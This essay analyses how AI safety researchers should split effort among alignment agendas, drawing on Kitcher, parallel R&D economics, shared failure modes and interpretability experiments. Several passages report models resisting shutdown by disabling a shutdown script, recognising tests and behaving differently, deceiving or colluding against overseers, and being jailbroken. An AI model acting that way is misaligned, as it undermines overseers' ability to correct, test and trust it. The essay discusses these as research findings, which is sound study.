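A forum essay, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, objects that Kitcher makes truth-seekers look more foolish than they are. Kitcher opens with two chemical theories that have 51% and 49% support. The essay argues that sensible scientists would suspend judgement and explore both. It adds that a neglected option might attract truth-seekers for the same reason it attracts prize-seekers, because it has more left to discover. The first point is right about near ties, but Kitcher also claimed that communities benefit from dissenters when everyone could reasonably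 agree that one theory is worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that the continents could not move, and he thought geology was better off because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift.

Kitcher's analysis of rival theories shows when a community should commit to one theory instead of dividing its effort. Committing gains u₁ if the chosen theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false. Dividing gains a smaller amount, u₂, if the work settles the question. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Dividing is better if p × u₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂) × u₁, where q₁ is the probability of the more probable theory and q₂ is that of the other. If p is one half and u₂ is half of u₁, the left side is 0.25u₁. At odds of 51 to 49, the right side is 0.02u₁, so the community should divide.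 At 70 to 30, it is 0.4u₁, so everyone should work on the more probable theory.

Many safety researchers care more about preventing a catastrophe than winning a prize. In Kitcher's terms, they could be "altruistically rational", willing to pursue an approach they consider inferior when this serves the common goal. To do so, they need to know how many people already work on each agenda and how much one more would add. Public estimates of staff numbers are too rough for this, and the choice also depends on each researcher's comparative advantage. Advocates of diversification also think the field has concentrated too heavily on one approach before. They say safety researchers put a very large share of their effort into reinforcement learning because it seemed the most likely route to AGI, and that too few worked on other kinds of deep learning until much later.

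In Kitcher's model, researchers know each method's chance of success. He defended this as a standard idealisation of the rough sense that too many people are doing the same thing. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative in which research approaches are points on a landscape and scientists discover the value of each point only by exploring. This is closer to the situation in AI safety, where nobody knows how much each approach can achieve.

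### Learning before committing

Suppose agenda A is viable with probability 0.4 and agenda B, independently, with probability 0.3. A viable agenda succeeds if the field commits to it, and one that isn't viable fails however many people work on it. Committing to A at once gives a 0.40 chance of success. If the field tests both agendas first and then moves everyone to one that passes, the chance is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 0.58. If the delay reduces that chance by a fifth, it is still 0.46. Committing to A at once would be better only if the delay reduced the 0.58 chance by more than about 31%.

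The value of information, before subtracting any loss from delay, is 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18. This equals the probability that A is hopeless and B is viable (0.6 × 0.3), because the tests improve the field's choice only in that case.

Testing A alone would therefore be just as good. The field would stay with A if it passed and otherwise move to B, and its chance of success would again be 0.58. Testing B as well helps only if there is a third agenda to fall back on, or if early work on B saves time later. Learning is thus a weaker argument for running many agendas at once than it first appears, but it is a good argument for testing the most promising agenda early and having a second one ready.

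### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Economists studied this choice between testing options together and testing them in turn long before AI safety was a field. The think tank RAND was advising the US Air Force on developing new weapons when one of its economists, Richard Nelson, built a mathematical model of competing projects in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He found the case for running several at once clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

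Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is good or poor, and each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months.

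With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two at once raises the chance that at least one is good from 40% to 64%, and lowers the expected cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. A third reduces the time to about 46 months but raises the expected cost to about $91 million. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

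Scherer objects that Nelson compared only different numbers of simultaneous prototypes. The Air Force could instead build one, develop it if it is good, and start another if it is poor. Building up to three prototypes in turn has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than building any number at once, but the expected time is 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, Nelson's three simultaneous prototypes are still better. Building up to three in turn is better than building two or three at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

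In AI safety, the harm from delay depends mostly on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If they are decades away, researchers can try agendas one after another and learn from each failure. But if they are only a few years away, researchers have to test several agendas at once, and some of that work will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Running projects in parallel and running them in sequence can be combined well. Scherer calculated the most profitable schedule for projects that each have a 1% chance of success. In one of his cases, the best number is 108 if all the projects have to run in the first year. If they can run over two years, the best number is up to 174, because an early success makes the second round unnecessary. The expected time to completion rises from 1 year to 1.42 years, but profits are substantially higher. A third or fourth round adds little. In earlier work, he had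 found that it is cheaper to start with fewer projects and add more if they fail. For projects with a 5% chance each and a target of a 95% chance of at least one success, the best sequence over six rounds was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects.

Scherer finds that learning between projects also matters. It strengthens the case for working in sequence if a failed project improves the odds of the next one, and for working in parallel if simultaneous projects can learn from each other. The best number of projects rises with the value of success and falls as each project's chance of success increases. For alignment, success is very valuable and most agendas probably have a low chance of it, so both considerations favour pursuing more agendas.

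Scherer assumes in most of these calculations that one success is enough. The case for parallel work is stronger if additional successes also have value. That probably applies to alignment, where an agenda that doesn't solve the problem may still produce a useful tool.

The US atomic bomb programme is his most famous example. In 1942 the government backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 separation by centrifuge was one of the two favourites, but less than a year later the government cancelled the centrifuge production plant because the method had proved intractable. The other favourite, gaseous diffusion, and a third method, electromagnetic separation, together supplied the material for the Hiroshima bomb. A programme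 that had committed everything to centrifuges in 1941 would have lost a year and had to start again. This dramatic case shows that parallel work can help, but not how often it does, because historians remember successful programmes better than expensive duplication that achieved nothing.

### How good the tests have to be

AI safety researchers have also learned from early attempts, although the lessons were less clear-cut. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known form of sparse coding, were interpretability's biggest bet, according to the summary of Nanda's interview with Wiblin. They have been useful for some purposes but have fallen short of early expectations, and probes, which are much simpler, have outperformed more elaborate techniques. The work took a lot of resources, but the results were valuable because they changed a later choice, leading Nanda's team to give the method lower priority.

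In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that most things a researcher could try aren't fruitful, so researchers need something that helps them "fail fast". His team looks for problems that matter for making AGI go well, that suit interpretability researchers, and that it can study empirically on today's models. He thinks many more problems meet the last criterion than a year earlier, because the models have improved. These are good criteria for a team that wants to learn quickly. But if the whole field used them, it would drop every agenda whose central claim concerns systems that don't exist yet, and it might need one of those agendas.

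An early test of such an agenda will probably be wrong some of the time, and the value of testing falls quickly as errors increase. If agendas A and B again have chances of 0.4 and 0.3 of being viable, and a test of A is right 80% of the time, the chance of success is 0.49, compared with 0.58 for a perfect test. If the delay reduces that chance by a fifth, it falls to 0.39, slightly worse than the 0.4 from committing to A without a test. A test that is right only 60% of the time has no value, because even after a bad result A would have a 31% chance of being viable, against 30% for B, so the field would stay with A whatever the result.

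## Do the approaches fail for different reasons?

Agenda B is little use as a fallback if it would fail for the same reason as agenda A. Most of the calculations so far assumed that the two succeed or fail independently, and the case for splitting the field depends heavily on that assumption.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much independence matters when developers use several safeguards on one system. They imagine ten safeguards, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and a catastrophe that happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10^−10. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, the chance is 0.1 and nine of the ten safeguards add nothing. A single safeguard with a 0.01 chance of failing would then be ten times less likely to fail than all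 ten together.

Even a small amount of correlation removes most of the benefit of combining safeguards. Suppose ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are independent except for a 1% chance of a condition that disables them all. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if the failures were fully independent. An eleventh safeguard helps only if it still works under the shared condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes current techniques for managing AI risk as all flawed, but adds that layering them can offer much stronger protection. The size of that improvement depends almost entirely on what the layers have in common.

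Research agendas work the same way. In the earlier example, moving 30 of 100 researchers from A to B raised the chance of success from 36.7% to 40.1%. If B succeeds only when A does, B adds nothing and the move just takes 30 people off A, so the chance falls to 33.0%. If the two agendas can never both succeed, the move raises the chance to 43.6%. The move improves the chance of success if A fails in more than about 35% of the cases where B succeeds. When the agendas are independent, A fails in 67% of those cases.

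Using different teams doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail separately. Five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 48 programs to one specification. The programs showed substantial common-mode failure, meaning that they tended to fail together. The paper also cites work finding that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. These results count against agendas in which one AI checks another. They are weaker evidence about agendas in general, since a theorist and an experimenter probably have less in common than two coding agents.

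A misaligned AI might also cause safeguards to fail together by working against all of them. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post in favour of layering, concedes that a sufficiently powerful system may be able to break every technique at once. It argues that the system won't know exactly which defences its developers have put in place. That may be true of the details of a company's monitoring. But researchers publish many alignment techniques, and developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a model may have learned about them.

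### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai also tried to work out which alignment techniques share weaknesses. Three of their seven techniques are RLHF, debate, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the method behind Constitutional AI. The other four are:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
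- Representation engineering, which finds patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result. The process repeats with the stronger AI.

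They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. In the table, "yes" means they judge that the technique has that failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax unpaid | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
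| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

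The safety tax is what developers give up to make sure a system is safe, including money but usually mostly performance. A rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would be safe, but few developers would accept the lost performance. RLHF and AI feedback have a low tax because they also make a chatbot more useful. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses ordinary fine-tuning, and representation engineering needs few resources. Debate takes several rounds and a human judge, but a model might be able to replace the judge, so Dung and Mai leave open how high its tax is. They expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models, and iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task.

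RLHF fails at very high capability because people can't give accurate feedback on statements far beyond their knowledge. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to sudden jumps in capability, since one generation of models may be too weak to supervise the next. Debate needs a judge who can follow it, and a gorilla could not judge a debate between people. Dung and Mai think representation engineering will probably work however capable the model is, because it acts on the network's internals, but this is a generous inference.

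A deceptive model could behave well during RLHF, AI feedback or weak-to-strong training and then change afterwards. It could also fool representation engineering, which developers apply only after the model has acquired its abilities. Debate counts as resistant to deception because honest debaters provably win under idealised assumptions, and Scientist AI does because a system without goals has no motive to deceive. Collusion needs at least two AIs, so it can't affect RLHF, but two debaters could work together against the judge.

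Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. It has appeared in models trained with RLHF, and Dung and Mai expect it wherever developers start from ordinary pre-training. Representation engineering may protect against it, because the effect seems to come from internal features linked to "evil" personas. RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate all depend on answers being easier to check than to produce. Every technique except Scientist AI could fail if a model learns the wrong lesson from its training, such as to be honest only in familiar situations.

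Dung and Mai's main finding is that the cheap techniques built on the standard training process share most of their failure modes. RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes. Every condition that threatens RLHF also threatens the other two, so the table gives no reason to expect either to be a good backup for it. Post-training teams, the largest group in Arb Research's staff count, work mainly on methods of this kind.

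Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. At least one of them withstands each condition except dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. By the same reading, at least one of representation engineering and Scientist AI withstands each of the seven conditions. But this considers the conditions one at a time. Both techniques may fail if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI and their ordinary models become deceptive early in training.

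The text and the table disagree in at least three places, both in the preprint, Dung and Mai (2025), and in the version published in July 2026. The table excludes deception and collusion as failure modes of iterated amplification, but the text describes both as risks. The text lists extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks it as unclear. The closing discussion excludes dangerous generalisation as a failure mode of representation engineering, but the detailed analysis describes it as a key one. The discrepancy over iterated amplification matters most, because Dung and Mai recommend that technique for having so few failure modes. It has two in the table but four in the text, which is more than representation engineering has. The finding about the cheap techniques doesn't change.

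All these verdicts are the authors' judgements, which they call highly exploratory. A shared failure mode also doesn't mean that two techniques always fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that models become deceptive early, and that if they do, each of two techniques has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the other. If nothing else can make them fail, each fails 10% of the time and both fail 2% of the time. That is twice the 1% expected if their failures were fully independent, but still much lower than the 10% risk of relying on one technique. To estimate risk from the table, a funder would need probabilities like these for every cell.

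The study also leaves out monitoring, control and safety evaluations. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work very differently from the seven techniques. The overlap across the whole field is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

Dung and Mai advise funders that a technique with unusual failure modes can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails along with everything else. This advice is sound even without exact numbers, and it gives Krakovna's call to cover different assumptions a firmer basis. Dung and Mai also want some methods kept in reserve. For instance, if models began to resist being shut down, it would help to already have a training method that makes such resistance less likely. A field can therefore usefully fund techniques that would never be used on the same system.

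### When one agenda harms another

An agenda may do more harm than wasting researchers' time. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that work on one idea of alignment can set back another. They distinguish task reliability (the system does what people ask), social judiciousness (it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society) and takeover avoidance (it doesn't pursue harmful ends in the real world).

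These ideas can conflict because some harms come from incompetence and others from competence. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. Reducing this helps reduce misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent. Someone worried about takeover may object that a misaligned model would then be better at scheming against its overseers. Training a model to keep offensive or alarming statements out of its written reasoning makes it look better behaved, but may also teach it to hide its intentions.

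Jha and colleagues show that such conflicts are possible but don't establish how large or common they are. One open question they list is how much the work on hallucination increases the abilities a model would need for scheming. They also accept that some projects, such as filtering training data, serve several ideas. They think anyone who claims that the ideas are broadly compatible needs to argue for it. They add that even outside testing can go wrong if auditors check for demographic bias when the real worry is a model that copies itself. But testing for the wrong property mostly wastes effort rather than undoing another project's work.

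The best reply is that one more safety researcher working on hallucinations probably changes little for good or ill, because companies want to reduce them anyway for commercial reasons. Still, a funder who cares mainly about takeover shouldn't assume that everything called alignment reduces that risk.

### Research that also speeds up AI

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes a more familiar negative effect, the capabilities externality, in which work that improves some measure of safety also makes the model more capable in general. Training on human preferences can do this because users prefer smarter models. Work on truthfulness can do it too, if the model becomes more truthful by becoming more accurate. The paper recommends working instead on honesty and on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It also recommends that researchers report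 their method's effect on general ability alongside its effect on safety.

Some safety researchers acknowledge that their own work could increase risk. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on human feedback, concedes that better models of what people want may hasten existential risk. *Representation Engineering* (2023) raises the less direct danger that companies and countries may race harder if people worry less about deceptive AI. So a technique that does well in Dung and Mai's table could still do harm that the table doesn't include. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned earlier that methods which work only on present systems could create a false sense of security.

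Faster AI progress leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which Dung co-wrote, points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. If the work on agenda B also brought dangerous AI closer, and the lost time cut the 40.1% chance of success by more than about a twelfth of its value, the field would have done better to keep everyone on agenda A.

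For most agendas the effect on capabilities is probably small, since companies already put enormous effort into them. It can be large when a technique becomes standard across the industry, as RLHF did. Researchers also can't always avoid it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may themselves hold back capabilities, because developers can't make good use of unsafe systems. If so, any agenda that succeeds will speed AI up to some extent. A more reasonable test, also from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, is whether the work improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have.

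Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give an extreme version of this worry. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it is better to refuse. Similarly, if every AI system will eventually have a serious safety failure, and more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, then postponing the first failure makes it worse.

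The argument can hold even if failure is not quite certain. If a late failure would be ten times as bad as an early one, safety measures reduce the expected harm only if they have a better than 90% chance of preventing failure altogether. But this assumes that an early failure stops development. If developers would repair the system and carry on, withholding safety measures adds a small disaster without preventing the large one, unless they learn enough from the small one. The argument is also weaker against research on limiting the damage, which could reduce the harm from a failure rather than only delay it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures can be reliable enough, because all safety mechanisms depend on fallible people and devices, a shared weakness that no choice of agendas can remove.

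### Is alignment the wrong goal?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) questions all alignment agendas. Großmann first argues that alignment has no well-defined target, because people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. Großmann also argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a system will meet it. It is provable that no procedure can always decide whether a sufficiently expressive system has a given alignment property. Finally, aligned systems may still do harm together. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

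Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures society already needs, and that resources should go now into reducing harm from AI and making institutions more resilient, for example against large numbers of AI-written applications and legal filings.

The objection about targets is strongest against plans to give an AI the whole of human values. Much of the field has narrower goals. Control researchers only need people to agree that a model shouldn't sabotage its work, and Jha and colleagues note that almost nobody wants an AI takeover.

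The proofs concern worst cases, and Großmann accepts that they don't rule out success in restricted settings. They count heavily against any agenda that promises a guarantee for every system in every situation, but matter less to a field trying to raise its chance of avoiding catastrophe from 37% to 40%. Großmann replies that even very rare failures add up. At ten million uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure rate means ten failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the failures are and whether another safeguard catches them, so Großmann's point is a better argument for layering safeguards with different weaknesses than for giving up on alignment.

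Großmann's claim that alignment isn't enough is better supported. Google DeepMind's plan, for example, leaves out harm from the interaction of many people and systems. But a gap in a portfolio is a reason to add something, and Großmann still calls alignment "an important form of risk control". To show that alignment research isn't worth the effort and money, Großmann would have to compare what the next researcher or dollar would add on each side, and the paper doesn't attempt this. Not everyone is waiting for alignment to be solved first, either. The organisational count includes nearly as many people in policy, governance and advocacy as in technical work, although it doesn't show how many of them work on resilience.

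## What do theory and experiments each contribute?

Alignment researchers disagree about method, and the widest split is between theory and experiments. Theorists make up only about 2% of the field's dedicated staff. Whether the field needs more of them depends on what researchers can learn from theory but not from experiments.

Theorists can study systems nobody has built and failures nobody has seen. Suppose a model passes 100,000 independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 (the usual 95% upper limit), which is far too high if a failure would be catastrophic. More tests would lower that limit, but they won't help if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in real use. A theorist can ask what evidence would be enough, and can sometimes show that a plan is flawed before anyone tries it.

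An example comes from cryptography, where most researchers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research, applies this idea to AI. If a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could hide things in the same way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center therefore plans to watch networks while they train. Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles anything this thoroughly, so the argument is a reason for caution about inspecting finished networks but doesn't prove that inspection would fail.

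Experiments correct mistakes and show which feared problems are real. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. But when they read the model's written reasoning, they found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

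Theory sometimes comes before experimental evidence. Researchers predicted for years that models would notice when someone was testing them and change their behaviour, but apart from minor hints, nobody saw this before 2025.

### Total credit and the next researcher

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum discussion that the vast majority of the technical work still needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover is empirical, measured both by hours and by the credit each kind of work will eventually deserve. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. Her main exception was the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, she noted, is her husband.

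Another commenter replied that theorists had identified the problem and worked out why it is hard. The commenter thought that empirical alignment research over the previous five years had mostly made AI more capable and had achieved almost nothing on alignment. Cotra agreed that the early writers had a big impact by raising the problem sooner, though she wasn't sure whether to call that theory or advocacy. She compared them to a company's founders, who tend to own about 10% of it once it is large. She thought much less of later theoretical attempts to solve the problem, such as MIRI's work on how an ideal agent should reason.

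These views are largely compatible, because the commenter was mostly defending past work and Cotra was mostly forecasting future work. Neither claim settles who should get the next grant. If theory eventually earns only 10% of the credit, but with 2% of the people, the average theorist will have contributed more than five times as much as the average experimenter. But the 10% might come from two or three exceptional people, and the next theorist might add nothing.

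Among researchers who shared her view of the problem, Cotra tended to be more excited about those running experiments. This preference is separate from her forecast about hours of work and matters more for a grant, but it was a judgement about the people and projects available in 2022. The field has since become overwhelmingly empirical, as she expected. That supports her forecast, but makes her preference a little less reliable as a guide to whether to add another experimenter now.

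She also explained why useful experiments can produce unimpressive papers. If AI systems are to find dangerous flaws in each other's answers, for instance, companies need tools and practice in getting them to do it. The first papers on such a method may teach readers nothing new about alignment, just as an account of how one company improved its management teaches little economic theory. The work is valuable mostly because it makes the method ready to use. So it would be a mistake to rank theory above experiments just because theory papers contain more ideas.

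### The sparse autoencoder experiments

The dispute is easiest to see in detail in mechanistic interpretability, because researchers there have tried both to build a complete account of neural networks and to get quick practical results. Sparse autoencoders were their main tool for building the complete account.

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. A single number in the list rarely stands for one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns, called latents, from a very large set. One set in Google DeepMind's experiments had about 131,000 latents. Researchers hoped that each latent would match a concept the model actually uses, so that a person could see which concepts the model was using at a given point.

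Researchers scored a sparse autoencoder mainly on how accurately it could reconstruct the model's activations and how few latents it needed. Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the latents against, so a better score might not mean a better understanding of the model.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users, including requests disguised with a "jailbreak" (wording meant to get round a model's safety training). They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will one day be good enough for ambitious purposes, the method should already make something possible that simpler tools don't.

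The simpler tool was a linear probe, which multiplies every number in the model's list by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results to classify a prompt as harmful or harmless. The sparse version could use only one latent, or a handful. The team expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts because, with only a few meaningful concepts available, it should be less likely to learn an accidental feature of the training examples.

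They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, using the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2. The test prompts included jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capital letters.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes using a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

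A further test suggested one reason. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the list instead of the original, performance fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts but by less than 0.003 on familiar ones. The autoencoder was therefore losing information that mattered for this task, mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. An early latent that separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders.

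*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study across many datasets, also found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe repeatedly getting promising results, only to see the advantage disappear when they tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win. Even finding accidental patterns in datasets didn't require sparse autoencoders. However, an Anthropic team did find that they had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

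Given these and several similar results, Google DeepMind's decision to give the method lower priority seems right, because the field had already put so much effort into it. The same test would be too harsh for a new idea, which may need years to beat a well-developed simple method.

Without a theory to interpret their experiments, Smith and colleagues couldn't say why their prediction had failed. The model might not treat harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly. The results showed that the tool wasn't worth the effort, but not whether the idea behind it was wrong. Afterwards, they were unsure whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task.

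### The turn to proxy tasks

By December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The researchers thought they had learned too little from sparse autoencoders in 2024 because they had measured accuracy and sparsity instead of usefulness. They now begin most projects with a proxy task.

A researcher first chooses an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping future models from acting differently during tests. Since those models don't exist yet, the researcher finds a present model with a similar fault and tries to remove it. The researcher starts with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and uses more elaborate ones only if those fail. Researchers may also explore without a task in mind, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the exploration is leading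 anywhere, and then wants a prediction that someone can test without using the vocabulary of interpretability.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When they were run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work that had gone into them.

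The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can drift away from the goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people try hard to improve it. For example, a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss any real strategic deception. The Sonnet result may have a similar flaw. The direction that researchers subtracted might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the subtraction would have created some of the 8% it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't think this happened, but someone has to check for it each time.

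Present models may also be easier to study than dangerous ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A commenter on the team's post expects this to stop working as models learn to look out for it, and would rather build a model organism that already knows about the trick and see which methods still work. The team accepts model organisms for testing one specific effect, but doubts that researchers will learn much by freely exploring such artificial models. The choice between these tasks depends on a guess about future systems, which researchers can't check by doing the tasks.

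Where no good proxy exists, the team usually prefers to wait for more capable models. One example it gives is detecting deception in AI systems that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which it considers extremely important but too uncertain to study productively now. Waiting is reasonable for one team but not for the whole field, so problems like this are a good place to fund a few theorists.

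### Gao's case for full understanding

A few days later, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition of fully understanding how networks work. He was giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's, and he had two reasons.

Understanding a model helps people choose between explanations that its outward behaviour can't separate. A scheming model and a well-aligned one may act the same. Gao compares present methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small clue, and the programmer can go on believing something false for a long time. A proper debugging tool shows what the program is doing and exposes several false assumptions at once.

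He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Someone who fixes software by switching settings on and off until the fault goes away doesn't know when the fix will fail.

Gao's evidence is a series of results on circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and the researchers left another major type of component out of their explanation. Gao and his colleagues have since trained models in which most connections are absent, and in these they can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.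 A person can often understand such a circuit completely in a day.

They also used a slightly stricter test than the 2022 study to check that they had found the right circuit. They replaced the activity of each part outside the circuit with that part's average over all the training text, and checked that the model still showed the behaviour. The 2022 study averaged only over examples of the task, which leaves more information about the task in the supposedly disabled parts.

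This is real progress on a hard problem, but the comparison is unfairly favorable to the new method because Gao's team built new models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. He concedes that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits, and that the method can't scale to the largest models. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, from which researchers might learn how to build the next one.

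Gao agrees with Google DeepMind that a field needs feedback from experiments, but they disagree about what to measure. Google DeepMind wants ambitious work tested on the same practical tasks as other work. Gao would use increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour, and he says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones. His measures are better than the ones that misled sparse autoencoder researchers, because a circuit that omits something important should fail them. But they don't test whether the understanding would help anyone catch a scheming model.

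A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone can fully understand a network, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. When a researcher disables a component, the rest of the network also partly compensates, which can make the component look unimportant. The commenter still wants the field's portfolio to include most of these ambitious agendas, because they may produce new tools and are more likely to work on very different AI systems.

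Another commenter makes what seems the best argument for keeping them. Practical methods mostly find a signal of bad behaviour and then use it to improve the model. The harder developers train against that signal, the more they reward models for hiding the behaviour. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead. Nobody has shown that it would, but if it did, the ambitious agenda could succeed where the practical one fails.

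Google DeepMind's researchers call ambitious work one bet among several and don't want it to stop. They claim only that the next interpretability researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks. They suspect that most people in interpretability still prefer curiosity-driven science, though they find it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is. Gao's argument is mostly about the value of success, so someone could accept it and still assign the next researcher to Google DeepMind's kind of project.

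### Can researchers plan for a breakthrough?

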